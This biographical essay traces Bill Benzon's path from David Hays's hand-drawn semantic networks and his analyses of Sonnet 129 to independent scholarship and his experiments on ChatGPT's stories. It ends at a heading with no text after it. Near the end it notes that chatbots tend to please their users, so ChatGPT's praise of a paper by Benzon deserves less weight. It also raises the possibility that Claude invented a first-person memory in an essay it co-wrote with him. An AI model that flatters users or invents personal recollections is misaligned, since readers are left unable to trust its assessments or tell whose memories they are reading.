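# Bill Benzon: from David Hays's computational linguistics to independent scholarship

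## How did a student of English come to computational linguistics, and what did he learn there?

William (Bill) Benzon is an independent scholar who earned a doctorate in English at the State University of New York at Buffalo in 1978 and now writes a good deal about artificial intelligence. Unusually for a literary scholar who comments on chatbots, he spent the mid-1970s learning to build models of meaning by hand under one of the founders of computational linguistics. The linguistics blog Language Log introduced him in *Hallucinations*, a 2023 post, as its "most prolific humanistic commentator" on GPTs, the family of language models behind ChatGPT.

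Hirst (2013), in *Computational Linguistics*, traced computational linguistics, the study of language by means of computation, to early research on machine translation, particularly a memorandum that the mathematician Warren Weaver circulated in July 1949. By the 1970s, when Benzon came to the field, researchers who wanted a computer to understand language relied on symbolic computing, in which programs work on explicit symbols by rules that people wrote and can read. Many of them represented a program's knowledge as a cognitive network, or semantic network, a diagram of meaning in which nodes are concepts and labelled links are the relations between them. Benzon (2011), in *Pursuing Lust in the Web of Language*, credited the idea to the researcher Ross Quillian and gave a small example. One link runs from "dog" to "animal" and means that a dog is an animal. Two others mark "dog" as the agent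 of "eat" and "liver" as the thing eaten, and together they represent the fact that dogs eat liver.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, and whatever the model has learned about dogs is spread across them, so a person cannot simply read it off. A person can inspect every link in a hand-drawn network, such as the one from "dog" to "animal", but somebody has to draw them all. Hirst noted that the systems of the 1970s typically had tiny vocabularies and covered a minute part of the world. Their builders demonstrated them on a handful of examples and assumed that a realistic store of knowledge would follow with some extra time and effort. In 2013 Hirst still considered getting that knowledge into a machine a major problem.

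### "Kubla Khan" and David Hays

Benzon came to computational linguistics through Coleridge's "Kubla Khan", the subject of the master's thesis he finished at Johns Hopkins in 1972. He recalled in *On the Poverty of Literary Cognitivism 2* (2015) that he read everything the library had on the poem and tried every critical method he knew without making progress. Then, on a hunch, he divided the text at its stanza breaks and line-end punctuation and drew the result as a tree. The first 36 lines fell into three sections. The middle section divided into three, and the middle of that divided into three again, while every other division was in two. The remaining 18 lines had a similar structure. The line that ends the first part, about a sunny pleasure-dome with caves of ice, is repeated in the innermost middle section of the second.

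He had taken one of the first university programming courses, and the boxes within boxes reminded him of nested control structures in a program. He said the pattern "smelled" of computation. The resemblance alone is weak evidence, because linguists draw trees for ordinary sentences too, and a tree shows how parts nest without showing what process put them there. But the critics he had read had not noticed the pattern, and he had not learned in his training what to do with it.

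He moved to Buffalo in the autumn of 1973 because its English department was friendly to experiment. The following spring a fellow student, Ralph Henry Reese, showed him a network diagram for stories about buried treasure and said he was working on it with David Hays in linguistics. Benzon already knew of Hays. In *How Now I and Thou* (2011), the eulogy he gave for Hays in 1995, he described reading a *Dædalus* article by Hays whose first paragraph was a single question about how language engenders love. Benzon took his thesis to Hays. He recalls in *Courtesies and Seams* (2018) that Hays read it, suggested several approaches Benzon had already tried, and agreed to take him on.

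David G. Hays (1928 or 1929–1995) had a doctorate in sociology from Harvard. According to his *New York Times* obituary, *David G. Hays, 66, a Developer Of Language Study by Computer* (Saxon 1995), he led the computational linguistics project at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, from 1955 to 1968 and then taught at Buffalo until 1980. Benzon adds in *Hays Tradition* that he was the founding chairman of Buffalo's linguistics department, from 1969. The RAND group worked on machine translation and chiefly studied Russian. Hirst singled out the group as one of the few that thought translation would have to wait for more research on language itself, and he credited Hays with coining the term "computational linguistics" in 1962. Hays also sat on the government-sponsored committee whose 1966 report led to deep cuts in funding for machine translation. The RAND group had marked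 up bodies of Russian text to see how the grammar worked in practice, an approach the field would return to two decades later, but at Buffalo Hays was drawing networks by hand.

In the autumn of 1974 Benzon enrolled in Hays's graduate seminar, where a handful of students read control theory, sociology, anthropology and literary criticism. Hays also came to his apartment once a week, and they worked at the kitchen table on exercises from *Mechanisms of Language*, a textbook that Hays never formally published. When Benzon asked at the start how long the semantic model would take to learn, Hays told him two to three months. Benzon privately thought he would be quicker, but it took him three. The labels on the links were easy, and he wrote in *Courtesies and Seams* that he spent the time learning to go back and forth between an English statement and a diagram of the meaning beneath it.

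He has since stressed the importance of that apprenticeship. In *ChatGPT tries to create a semantic network model for Shakespeare’s Sonnet 129* (2025), he recalled bringing Hays one to three diagrams each week and hearing why they did not work. He said he understood the published research only after he had learned to make the diagrams himself. When he asked ChatGPT for a network of the sonnet, it produced sensible commentary but no plausible diagram, which he attributed to its lack of such interactive practice. He may be right, but one session with one system in mid-2025 cannot rule out other explanations, such as ChatGPT simply being bad at drawing labelled diagrams.

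Hays also ran a research group at his home in Wanakah, on Lake Erie. Anyone could put an item on the agenda. The group worked through the list in order and carried unfinished items over to the next meeting. Before or after each meeting everyone cooked and ate together, which Hays regarded as part of the education. Most of the discussion extended the theory in *Mechanisms of Language*, so the members had a common vocabulary. Benzon remembers them stating problems and quite often solving them.

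Benzon was paid to write abstracts of new articles and technical reports for the *American Journal of Computational Linguistics*, which Hays edited. Hays wanted each abstract to give the main result, so that a hurried reader could skip the article. Many authors did not supply such abstracts, so Benzon had to read the papers and write them himself. The papers covered linguistics, computer science, artificial intelligence and information science. When the journal *Computers and the Humanities* asked Hays for a survey of the field, he had Benzon draft it. "Computational Linguistics and the Humanist" appeared in 1976 under both names, though Benzon no longer remembers which of them wrote the final version.

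Most of this story comes from Benzon, decades afterwards, but some of it can be checked. The masthead of *The Finite String* (1975), the newsletter carried in the Association for Computational Linguistics' journal that November, lists Hays as editor and William Benzon as editorial assistant, with an editorial address in Wanakah. The same issue credits its new style of bibliography to a program by the linguist Martin Kay, running on equipment at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. That agrees with *Martin Kay, pioneering computational linguist, has died* (2021), where Benzon described typing copy at Hays's house and sending it to Kay for laser printing. Benzon is the only source for the kitchen table and the group's meetings.

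### The model in the dissertation

Buffalo's English department let doctoral students show competence in a related discipline instead of a foreign language. Benzon chose computational psycholinguistics. Half of his dissertation, *Cognitive Science and Literary Theory* (1978, 359 pages), is a technical account of a model of the mind.

The model has a layer of perception and action at the bottom and a cognitive network on top. Benzon describes the network of *Mechanisms of Language* as more or less standard for its day, when researchers at Yale, MIT and elsewhere were building similar ones. The bottom layer came from William Powers's *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), which Hays read and decided to use as the network's foundation. The research group worked on how to connect the two, and Hays gave his solution in *Cognitive Structures*, which he finished in 1975 and published in 1981.

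Powers described behaviour as a stack of feedback loops. A thermostat is a simple feedback loop that compares the measured temperature with a set temperature and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. In Powers's account, an animal similarly acts to keep its perceptions near reference values, and a higher loop sets the reference values of the loops below it. The lowest loops deal with intensities, meaning the strength of a stimulus. Higher loops deal with sensations, configurations, sequences and programs.

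Each level except the lowest has its own type of node in the network. Benzon matched the levels to the node types in an abstract of the dissertation's fourth chapter, "The Web of Knowledge". The examples in the second column here are illustrations.

| Level in Powers's hierarchy | Example | Node in the network | Kind of word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensities | the brightness of a light | none | none |
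| Sensations | a colour | property | adjective, adverb |
| Configurations | the shape of a dog | entity | noun |
| Sequences | the movements and sound of a bark | event | intransitive verb |
| Programs | finding food, chewing it, stopping when it has gone | plan | transitive verb |

This is more convincing as a proposal about where the central cases of each word class get their meaning than as a rule of grammar. As a rule it would soon fail, because "The jar contains honey" has a transitive verb even though the jar has no plan.

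The systemic network holds what a person knows about kinds of things, using nodes for properties, entities, events and plans. Some of its links join nodes of the same type that differ in detail, such as "dog" and "animal". In the episodic network above it, a single node assigns a place and time to a coherent piece of the systemic network, turning general knowledge about dogs and food into a particular occasion. The third network, the gnomonic, deals with the status of what the other two contain, such as whether it is known or merely supposed, and regulates the exchange between thought and language.

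An example, not taken from the dissertation, is the sentence "The brown dog ate the liver and barked". The intensity of the light reaching the eye gets no node. "Brown" is a sensation and becomes a property. "Dog" and "liver" are configurations and become entities. "Barked" has no object, so it becomes an event with the dog as its agent, while "ate" becomes a plan, with the dog as agent and the liver as the thing eaten. An episodic node ties these together and places them in, say, the kitchen last night. The gnomonic network deals with whether the speaker saw this happen, heard about it from a neighbour or made it up.

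That covers things a person can see, touch or do. "Charity" is harder, since charitable acts have no shape or sound in common. Hays's answer, published in 1973, was metalingual definition. The name comes from the linguist Roman Jakobson, who used "metalingual" for the capacity to use language to talk about language, as when someone asks "What did you say?" In *Narrative and Abstraction* (2013), Benzon explained that Hays extended the notion by defining an abstract word with a story told in general terms. Charity, for example, is when someone does something nice for someone else without thought of reward. In the diagram, a metalingual link connects the node for "charity" to the head of the whole episode, because the word applies to the entire pattern rather than to any one participant. Any event that fits the pattern counts as a case of charity.

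"Reward" is abstract too, because apples, jewellery and a holiday in Bermuda can all be rewards but share no physical feature. It therefore needs its own story inside the story that defines charity. Definitions can nest this way to any depth, but the chain has to stop somewhere if the words are to mean anything. In the Buffalo model, it stops at the nodes that rest directly on perception and action. Benzon now says the group was doing what others later called embodied cognition. In a 1990 paper, he and Hays listed metalingual definition as one of four sources of abstract ideas, alongside metaphor, theorization and model building.

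### Sonnet 129

Benzon had meant to use all this on "Kubla Khan", but he could not get the networks to fit together, so he turned to Shakespeare's Sonnet 129, "Th' expence of Spirit", instead. His first analysis, "Cognitive Networks and Literary Semantics", appeared in 1976 in the centennial issue of the literary journal *MLN*. He covered 30 or 40 sheets of paper or more with draft diagrams, tracing paths through each draft and revising it. He chose eleven diagrams for the paper, then wrote the prose to explain them. The sonnet was also the main example in his dissertation, and he returned to it in "Lust in Action: An Abstraction" (1981).

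The analysis starts from a story of three episodes. A person desires someone and will do anything to have them, then has sex, then feels shame. Each episode has a node, and a further node stands for the sequence as a whole. The next step is path tracing, which means following the words of the poem from node to node. In the version that Benzon gave in 2011, the opening line and a half refers to the whole sequence, and the poem then narrows to desire and stays there to the end of the first quatrain. Line 5 goes from sex to shame. Line 6 starts again at desire and moves to sex, and line 7 opens on shame. The third quatrain covers the same ground much faster and in changing order. "Had, having, and in quest to have" runs through the story backwards, from shame to sex to desire. (Benzon's labels from 2011 have the last of those phrases as shame, which must be a slip, because the words describe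 desire. It says something for the method that a reader can catch him at it. A slip in an ordinary critical essay would be harder to pin down.)

Lines 7 and 8 compare lust to bait laid on purpose to drive mad the animal that swallows it. Benzon analyzed this comparison by pattern matching, which looks for two pieces of network with the same arrangement of links. The three episodes of the animal's story correspond to desire, sex and shame. His analysis departed from the theory of metaphor in George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By*, which holds that people understand an abstract matter by mapping a more concrete one onto it, as when they think of life as a journey. In *Narrative and Abstraction* he argued that neither story in the sonnet is the ground of the other, since the poem has established lust before the animal appears and the animal's story makes sense on its own. He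 took both to be instances of a third, more abstract pattern that has no name. The simile also includes an agent who laid the bait, and the story of lust has no such agent. Benzon asked who the corresponding agent might be and left the question to the reader.

The final couplet begins "All this the world well knows". Benzon read "this" as everything the first twelve lines evoke, taken as one object. A metalingual link ties the single word to the whole sequence, just as such a link ties "charity" to its story. The couplet can then refer to knowing the sequence and failing to shun it. This is the best part of the analysis, because the network specifies what changes at line 13, where any attentive reader will notice a shift in stance. It does so with the same device that Hays had introduced for a quite different purpose.

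Benzon acknowledged that the networks are independent of the poem, and that a man who says of a woman "I want her" calls on the same first episode that Shakespeare does. So the model describes the concepts behind the sonnet without explaining why these words in this order make a good poem. He also held that all competent readers divide the text into the same parts and differ only in the meanings they bring to the smallest ones. There is psychological evidence that people process sentences in such parts. Benzon extended it to entire texts, "perhaps rashly" in his own phrase, and reported no test on actual readers of the sonnet.

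Benzon also did not write a program. He drew the model as diagrams, which were never run on a computer. His case for calling it computational rests on the work of two of Hays's other students, Teiji Furugori and Brian Phillips, who did run networks of this type on a computer. Furugori simulated the memory processes used in driving a car, and Phillips worked on coherence in discourse. Their dissertations date from 1974 and 1975, and Benzon's bibliography of the group places both in the phase before Hays rebuilt the theory on Powers's loops. They show that a computer could run the earlier kind of network, but they don't support the perceptual foundation, which is the more original half of what Benzon presented in 1978.

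He valued the exercise most for keeping the text and the mind apart, as he explained in *On the Poverty of Literary Cognitivism 2*. Critics tend to speak of the meaning "in" a poem. With a network on one sheet of paper and the poem on another, he could treat meaning as something that happens when a reader's mind moves through the words, and he could change the model of the mind without changing the text. He has held to that principle, though he acknowledged that the particular model needed a great deal of work and might have to be scrapped.

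The method never explained "Kubla Khan". Size was also a problem. The sonnet's fourteen lines had taken eleven diagrams, the version in the dissertation was even more complex, and Benzon could not imagine the network for a Shakespeare play, let alone a Victorian novel. The sonnet was the last text he examined this way. He and Hays kept writing together until Hays died in 1995, but they mostly gave up the network notation, which Benzon says was too difficult.

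## How has he worked since leaving the university?

Benzon went from Buffalo to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), an engineering university in Troy, New York, where he taught in the Department of Language, Literature, and Communication. Only part of his work there was literary. He spent the summer of 1981 leading the information systems group of a NASA project on computer science in the space programme, according to *On the Differences between Artificial and Natural Minds* (2022), an account of his career that he wrote for a grant application. Also in 1981, he and Hays wrote a software report for an Air Force research centre. In January 1985 he wrote a technical report on ontology in computerized manufacturing, meaning the kinds of thing a manufacturing program has to recognize. That month *Byte* magazine ran his article on the Macintosh and visual thinking, which had started as a letter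 complaining about the machine's reviewers.

He failed to get tenure and left RPI in 1985. In *Rejected @NLH! Part 1* (2017), he wrote that his early publications and training had set him up for a good career, but that he and the profession went in different directions. This is easy to believe, since few English departments of the time had anyone who could judge a cognitive network.

*Courtesies and Seams* describes his working life after RPI as "this and that, sometimes making money, sometimes not". According to ELMCIP's *Bill Benzon*, an entry in a database of electronic literature, he worked as a technical writer and as a consultant to NASA, the Air Force, New York State and private companies. He was also a Senior Scientist at MetaLogics, where he worked on knowledge representation (putting what people know into a form that a program can use) for health services on the web. Hays had taught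 him knowledge representation at the kitchen table. With Richard Friedhoff he wrote *Visualization: The Second Computer Revolution* (1989), a coffee-table book on computer graphics.

### The collaboration with Hays

After Hays left Buffalo, Benzon travelled to New York City every few months to work with him. They talked and drew diagrams until they got stuck. Then they lay back in what Benzon calls "fitful reverie", occasionally making remarks that satisfied neither of them, until they made progress and Hays sat down at the computer to write up notes. Hays knew mathematics and social science, and Benzon knew music and literature. They took care to acknowledge who had had which idea, and Benzon thinks of those acknowledgments as seams that marked where their skills joined.

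Benzon and Hays's broadest paper on the mind, *Principles and Development of Natural Intelligence* (1988), tied each of five principles to a part of the brain and a stage of evolution. Benzon recalled in *Natural intelligence Revisited* (2026) that they began it in 1985 at his parents' kitchen table by listing about fifty findings, models and mathematical ideas they wanted to include. They sorted the items into five groups and ended up with a principle for each. In *Hays Tradition*, Benzon put the drafting in the early 1980s, but 1985 fits better with his memory that publication took three years.

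| Principle | What it accounts for | Where in the brain | Stage of evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | feeling | reticular formation, in the brainstem | vertebrates |
| Diagonalization | coherence | neocortex | reptiles |
| Decision | action | areas of cortex specialized by mode | mammals |
| Figural | mental representation | secondary areas of cortex | primates |
| Indexing | analysis | the mechanisms of language | modern humans |

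Each principle presupposes the ones above it in the table. Benzon and Hays held that children acquire them in the same order, in step with psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of intellectual development.

The figural principle was Benzon and Hays's answer to a dispute over whether the mind represents things as statements or as whole shapes. They drew on the mathematician Miriam Yevick, who had compared two ways of identifying an object. As Benzon summarized her result in *Computation, Chess, and Language in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), step-by-step symbolic processing is more efficient for geometrically simple objects, and neural networks are more efficient for complex ones. People recognize a friend's face at a glance, for instance, though it is much harder to specify in a sentence than a triangle is. Benzon and Hays called whole-pattern processing holographic, after the optical technique,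 and argued that language and higher thought need both kinds of processing working together.

They were not specialists in most of the fields they used, and Benzon says nobody could have been. He defends the range as a form of caution, because a model of the mind has to be computable and fit behaviour, the brain, evolution and child development, and each of these requirements rules out some models. The strategy is sound, but matching each principle to one brain region and one group of animals looks too neat. For example, the principle assigned to reptiles is supposed to reside in the neocortex, but reptiles have a simpler cortex and no neocortex in the strict sense.

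### Cognitive ranks

The two men next turned from the brain to history. In *The Evolution of Cognition* (1990, reprinted in 2006 in *Substance Use & Misuse*), Hays and Benzon argued that new processes of thought appear as cultures evolve, and that these change what people can achieve enough to sort cultures into four ranks. In their account, each rank has its own method of forming abstract ideas, and a particular medium makes that method routine. A first version of the idea was in Benzon's 1978 dissertation. Benzon (2014) gave rough dates for the ranks in a guide to the theory.

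| Rank | Medium | Method | Process of thought | Began, years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | speech | metaphor | abstraction | 50,000 |
| 2 | writing | metalingual definition | rationalization | 5,000 |
| 3 | calculation | algorithm | theorization | 500 |
| 4 | computing | control | model building | 50 |

Metalingual definition, which Hays had used for "charity", gives the meaning of an abstract word through a story. An algorithm is a fixed procedure that gets a result in a finite number of steps. In a computer program, control determines which step comes next.

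Benzon's main example is the arrival of decimal arithmetic in Europe. There is no obvious way to multiply the Roman numerals XLVII and XXXVI on paper. A child can learn to multiply the same numbers written as 47 and 36: 47 times 6 is 282, 47 times 30 is 1,410, and the sum is 1,692. Each digit's value depends on its position, so the same steps work for numbers of any size. Benzon argues that once Europeans had fully absorbed this arithmetic from the Arabs, they had a new way of organizing thought, which made possible the scientific and industrial revolutions and, indirectly, the novel.

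The dates are hard to reconcile with any simple version of this. Arab mathematicians had decimal arithmetic for centuries without an industrial revolution, and Hays and Benzon placed the first rationalization in ancient Greece, when writing was already more than two thousand years old. So the medium may be necessary for a new rank, but it can't be enough. Benzon allows for some delay, since people need time to work out a new system, and he concedes that the theory explains little about how cultures change.

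The ranks are cumulative. Hays and Benzon considered the fourth rank incomplete and held that parts of every population still think by the methods of earlier ranks. In separate papers, Benzon traced a similar progression in storytelling, from tale to epic to novel, and in music, from rhythm to melody to harmony. He also warned against extrapolating from the dates of the ranks, which would put the start of a fifth rank about five years ago.

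Other writers had already described much of this. Benzon pointed out that the futurist Alvin Toffler's agricultural, industrial and electronic "waves" correspond to ranks 2 to 4. In Semioticon's *Lecture Three* (2023), he acknowledged that many people had discussed the importance of writing and mathematics, and said that he and Hays had added an account of the underlying mental capacities. That account is the valuable part of the theory, and also the least tested. Benzon wrote that they would have welcomed computer simulations of the mechanisms, but that neither computing nor their own thinking was advanced enough.

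Hays's last book, *The Measurement of Cultural Evolution in the Non-Literate World*, came out in 1997, two years after his death. In it he reviewed the existing scales of cultural complexity, found them weak on the whole and tried to build a better one. He decided that no single number could measure complexity, so he rated 379 cultures on eleven aspects, including law, religion, craft and war. His conclusion is a difficulty for anyone who wants to place whole societies on a single scale, but it does not refute the ranks, because the cultures in his survey had no writing and would mostly belong in rank 1.

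### *Beethoven's Anvil*

After Hays died, Benzon kept working on cultural evolution, often through music. He and Hays had looked for the "genes" of culture, or memes, in public things such as artifacts and performances, disagreeing with writers who locate them inside people's heads. Benzon's example is "Rhythm Changes", the chord sequence of George Gershwin's "I Got Rhythm". Over about two decades of performances, it became something jazz musicians used apart from the song. In his account, a player learns to reconstruct the sequence from what is publicly available rather than receiving a copy from another player's brain. The sequence's function is to let people play together, so he calls it a coordinator.

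That function is the subject of his second book, *Beethoven's Anvil* (Benzon, 2001), which has a preface titled "Speculative Engineering". In it, he set out to explain music from the brain up to the history of jazz. His main thesis is that music couples the brains of the people who make it. He argued that people make music in order to coordinate closely, reversing the usual view that they coordinate closely in order to make music. He even treated a group of music-makers as having a single mind while they perform. He also cited ethnographic evidence that the basic form of music-making involves everyone, including infants on their mothers' backs, and that the concert with a silent audience came later.

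A reviewer at the blog Musical Perceptions wrote in 2005 that *Beethoven's Anvil* was well researched and clear about where fact ended and speculation began. The reviewer also noted a bias towards evolutionary psychology, which explains mental traits by the advantages they gave our ancestors, and thought the book too focused on social psychology to assign in class. *The Guardian* called it "intriguing", and the book's publicity includes warm praise from the historian William McNeill. The publicity also names the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, but Freeman was hardly a neutral judge, since Benzon had corresponded with him at length and built the book's account of music on his work.

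There is good reason to think that a shared rhythm synchronizes people. The claim that they form a group mind is much stronger, and synchronized players could equally be separate minds attending to the same beat. The fact that music bonds people now also doesn't establish that it evolved for that purpose.

### Publishing from outside

Benzon came to blogging through a discussion of an anthology, *Theory's Empire*, at The Valve, a group blog about literature. In *Academic Publishing, A Personal History, Part 2* (2012), he wrote that he joined in without having read the book. He knew the background because he had been a student at Johns Hopkins when French literary theory arrived there, and he later became a contributor to the blog. Introducing himself to an online course, Benzon (2014) said he had blogged at New Savanna since April 2010 and had reached his 2,500th post in July 2014, an average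 of about eleven posts a week.

He writes posts on a subject until he has enough to bundle into a working paper, which doesn't need a journal's approval. He began working this way in 2010, while preparing an essay on cultural evolution for the National Humanities Center. He wrote a series of background posts, gathered them into a PDF of 64 pages and more than 30,000 words, and put it on the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), a repository for research papers. By the end of 2012 he had done the same with posts on *Apocalypse Now*, *Heart of Darkness*, Disney's *Fantasia* and *Dumbo*, and the sociologist Bruno Latour. He now posts the papers on Academia.edu and ResearchGate as well.

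He also writes for 3 Quarks Daily, a website that carries original columns alongside other people's work. In an October 2015 column, illustrated with his own photographs, he asked whether the internet had wrecked his mind and said he thought it hadn't. In a more recent column, he compared investing in AI to buying shares in a whaling voyage under a captain who knows ships but not whales.

The working papers let him publish at whatever length an idea needs and include as many film stills as he likes. He can also see how many people download them, which he says is more than he ever learned from publishing in journals. In *Personal Observations on Entering an Age of Computing Machines* (2015), he credited the internet with letting him function as an intellectual in a way that was impossible before.

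But he acknowledges that the papers lack the full citation and comparison with other work that a journal would expect. In 2012 he wrote that they have "no standing in the formal academic world", adding, "But then neither do I." Ten years later he reported that his Academia.edu page was in the 99.9th percentile for views. Those views show that people open the papers, but they don't show whether other researchers have checked them or built on them.

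He also hadn't given up on journals altogether. He wrote his 2017 post about his career after *New Literary History* turned down an essay on computation and literary form, which prompted the post. He also had a connection to the journal that published much of his formal work. The author's note to *Beethoven's Anvil* lists him as an associate editor of the *Journal of Social and Evolutionary Systems*, which had printed most of the papers on cultural evolution under that name and an earlier one.

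The lack of an editor or a deadline may matter as much as the lack of a referee. In 2012 he planned a book, *Five Animated Features*, and expected to blog all of it within a year or so. By 2022 he had analyzed more than thirty texts and films, but most of the analyses were still in working papers. His work on "Kubla Khan" was also unfinished, and the grant application that year proposed returning to it. On his LessWrong profile, *The Story of My Intellectual Life*, he compares himself to a man who set out to hitch-hike from New York to Los Angeles and ended up on Mars, or possibly on an abandoned film set.

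### Writing with chatbots

Since early 2026, Benzon has published some text written by chatbots. The February working paper on chess and language contains an article about the principles of intelligence that he had Anthropic's Claude 4.5 generate after several days of dialogue. In the introduction, which he wrote himself, he quotes Claude's wording of the first principle. In March he posted *The Shock and the Narrowing* (2026), an essay on how ChatGPT's success affected AI research. In an opening note, he says that Claude composed the essay after an exchange of more than 7,100 words, and that the essay is more creative than a summary of that exchange.

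For the working paper he released on 6 April 2026, Benzon also asked ChatGPT 5.2 to assess the 1988 paper on natural intelligence as a third party and told it not to defend the paper. ChatGPT replied that the paper was not a correct theory of mind and that its brain anatomy and evolutionary stages had aged poorly, but that its "central agenda has held up surprisingly well". Benzon responded, "I'll take it." He printed the full review, along with ChatGPT's comments on a section about control that he and Hays had cut from the original.

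The criticisms are specific and probably right. The praise deserves less weight, because ChatGPT could identify the person asking as one of the paper's authors, and chatbots tend to please their users. In February, Benzon had noticed that ChatGPT's response to another of his papers reflected their earlier conversation. A neuroscientist's review would be more informative, but an independent scholar may have trouble getting one for a forty-year-old paper.

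With Hays, he had kept track of who contributed each idea. He now discloses the models' part in a note at the top of an essay, but the note cannot show which ideas were theirs. In the March essay, a passage about Apollo programme scientists includes the words "and I have met a number of them". Benzon worked on a NASA project in 1981 and may well have met some of them, but a reader cannot tell from the essay whether the memory is his or Claude made it up.

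## What did he conclude from ChatGPT's stories?

Benzon began using ChatGPT on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released it, with nothing particular in mind. He wrote in *Stories by ChatGPT* (2023) that this was his first chance to play with a "language engine". A friend sent him a ChatGPT story about a hero, and Benzon noticed that it had ring form, in which the episodes mirror one another around a central one. He did not follow that up, but he kept asking ChatGPT for stories, and by the middle of March 2023 he had more than 300.

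Benzon wanted to know how a program that produces one token at a time can write a coherent story. Unlike the symbolic storytelling programs of the 1970s and 1980s, ChatGPT had no hand-written rules, so he tried to work out from its stories what made them coherent.

### Changing one character

Benzon took his method from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who worked through hundreds of myths in the four volumes of *Mythologiques*. Lévi-Strauss started with one myth, compared it with a second that was similar but systematically different, and described the difference as a transformation. He was limited to myths that people had already told, but Benzon could have ChatGPT write new stories. Benzon gave it a story, asked for the same story with a different hero or villain, and noted what else changed. His working paper *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering* (2023) contains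 twelve of these experiments.

All twelve are based on a story that ChatGPT had written about a Princess Aurora. In two of them, Benzon replaced her with XP-708-DQ without saying who or what that was. The table compares the original with one of the XP-708-DQ retellings, using the five segments he divided the hero stories into. "Donné", French for "given", is a critic's term for the opening situation.

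| Segment | Princess Aurora | XP-708-DQ |
|---|---|---|
| Donné | A kind princess has golden hair, sparkling blue eyes and a beautiful singing voice. | An advanced robot has a silver body, glowing red eyes and a gift for solving problems. |
| Disturb | A dragon terrorizes the kingdom, and the knights cannot defeat it. | A witch casts a spell on the kingdom, and the knights cannot stop her. |
| Plan | Aurora decides to act and travels for days through cold and snow to the dragon's lair. | The robot decides to act and travels for days through mountains and forests to the witch's lair. |
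| Execute | She sings until the dragon is calm. | It fights the witch and beats her with its technology. |
| Celebrate | The people cheer, and she lives happily ever after. | The people cheer, and it lives happily ever after. |

The name alone led ChatGPT to turn the hero into a robot, which wins by means suited to a robot. Other details barely changed. For example, everyone who knows the robot loves it, just as everyone loved Aurora. Benzon was puzzled that a witch replaced the dragon, since a robot could have fought a dragon perfectly well. In the sixth experiment, the same name led ChatGPT to set the story in a distant galaxy, where aliens attack in spaceships.

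He concluded that the number of changes in a story depends roughly on how different the new character is from the old one. Replacing Princess Aurora with a prince changed little. Henry the Eloquent calmed the dragon by talking to it, while William the Lazy guided his knights from the safety of his castle. When Benzon turned Aurora into a giant chocolate milkshake, the dragon became a heatwave that melted the kingdom's desserts in one run and an erupting volcano in another. The milkshake is his best case, since ChatGPT twice produced a danger suited to a milkshake. He took such results as evidence that the model has a conceptual ontology, a system of categories that determines what can sensibly be said of the things in each.

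Any single change is weak evidence, because ChatGPT chooses its tokens partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt will differ. To know which changes resulted from replacing Aurora with a robot, Benzon would have had to ask for many retellings that kept Aurora and count how often the dragon still turned into something else. He did not report such a baseline.

ChatGPT also lost track of characters. In a related series, Benzon replaced the dragon with an "unaligned robot" and asked for a similar story about a hero called Eliezer. ChatGPT wrote about a dragon instead. Its second attempt had a sorceress, and when Benzon asked what had happened to the robot, ChatGPT replied that his story had not mentioned one, then described the robot in the next sentence. The robot appeared in the new story only after he named it in the instruction as well as in his own story. He suspected that ChatGPT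 had failed at variable binding, or keeping track of which character fills which role.

The five segments are weaker evidence still, because the prompt already contained them. Benzon himself thought ChatGPT could have produced its retellings without any general knowledge of plots, by copying the original story with one element exchanged. He pointed to induction heads, small circuits that researchers at Anthropic had found, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If he was right, a prompt with no story in it would better test what ChatGPT has learned about stories.

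### The default story

Benzon had been using such prompts too. "Tell me a story" nearly always gave him a fairy tale. In a 2023 Language Log post, *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk*, he shared the latest of several stories about Jack, a beanstalk and a giant. He remarked in the comments that none of the 100 to 200 stories he had got from his two most open prompts was sad, though he could get a sad one by asking for it.

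On 13 October 2023 he reduced the prompt to one word, "story". He collected ten stories in a single session and ten more in a fresh session each. ChatGPT takes the whole session into account, so he expected more variety among the stories from the single session. A quick look at the heroes seemed to support this, with two called Elara in the single session and five in the separate ones. He said this needed further analysis, which it does, because if the seven Elaras were scattered at random over the twenty stories, a split at least that uneven would occur about 35% of the time.

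The plots were much more uniform. In 19 of the 20 stories, the protagonist ventures into the world and learns something that benefits the community at home. The exception has no magic and is about a girl named Lily, who makes chalk drawings around a city with an artist. Benzon called the common plot ChatGPT's prototypical story and assumed it was an abstraction over all the stories in the training data.

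It could equally come from ChatGPT's second stage of training, in which human ratings steer the model towards answers people like. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Benzon reposts much of this work, illustrated the effect with invented figures. Suppose the model opens a story with "Once" 10% of the time and "Happy" 5% of the time. The "Once" stories are generic and score well, while the "Happy" ones try to imitate Tolstoy and fail. Repeated training might then push "Once" up to 90%. Benzon accepted that the second stage must have had some effect. Running his prompt on the same model before and after that stage would show how much, but he only had access to the finished model.

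The same uniformity appears in a far larger sample. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities, 11,800 in all. In the dominant plot, someone who lives in or returns to a small town solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organizing a community event. The Norwegian version adds forest spirits, and the Ghanaian one adds a festival of traditional dance. In some of the Indian stories the hero leaves to get an education, though many of these heroes return home.

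This plot differs slightly from Benzon's, whose heroes bring home something new rather than restore something old. The difference may be due to the model or to Rettberg and Wigers's prompt, which asked for a "potential" story of each nationality. They included "potential" because without it, the model often summarized existing novels in early tests. When they later dropped the word, the model wrote most of the stories in the country's language. If one word can change the stories this much, any "default" story is partly a product of the prompt.

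They also disagree with Benzon about what produces the plot. In their view, LLMs "do not explicitly model narrative structures" and simply generate strings of words from statistical predictions. But they grant that the stories follow a recognizable pattern that nobody programmed, which is most of what Benzon wanted to explain. The essay *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung* likens an LLM to a storytelling tradition, a large stock of generic material from which a teller produces particular tales in fairly predictable ways. The comparison is compatible with both views, and the essay names Benzon among those who had also arrived at it.

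### Stories it would not tell

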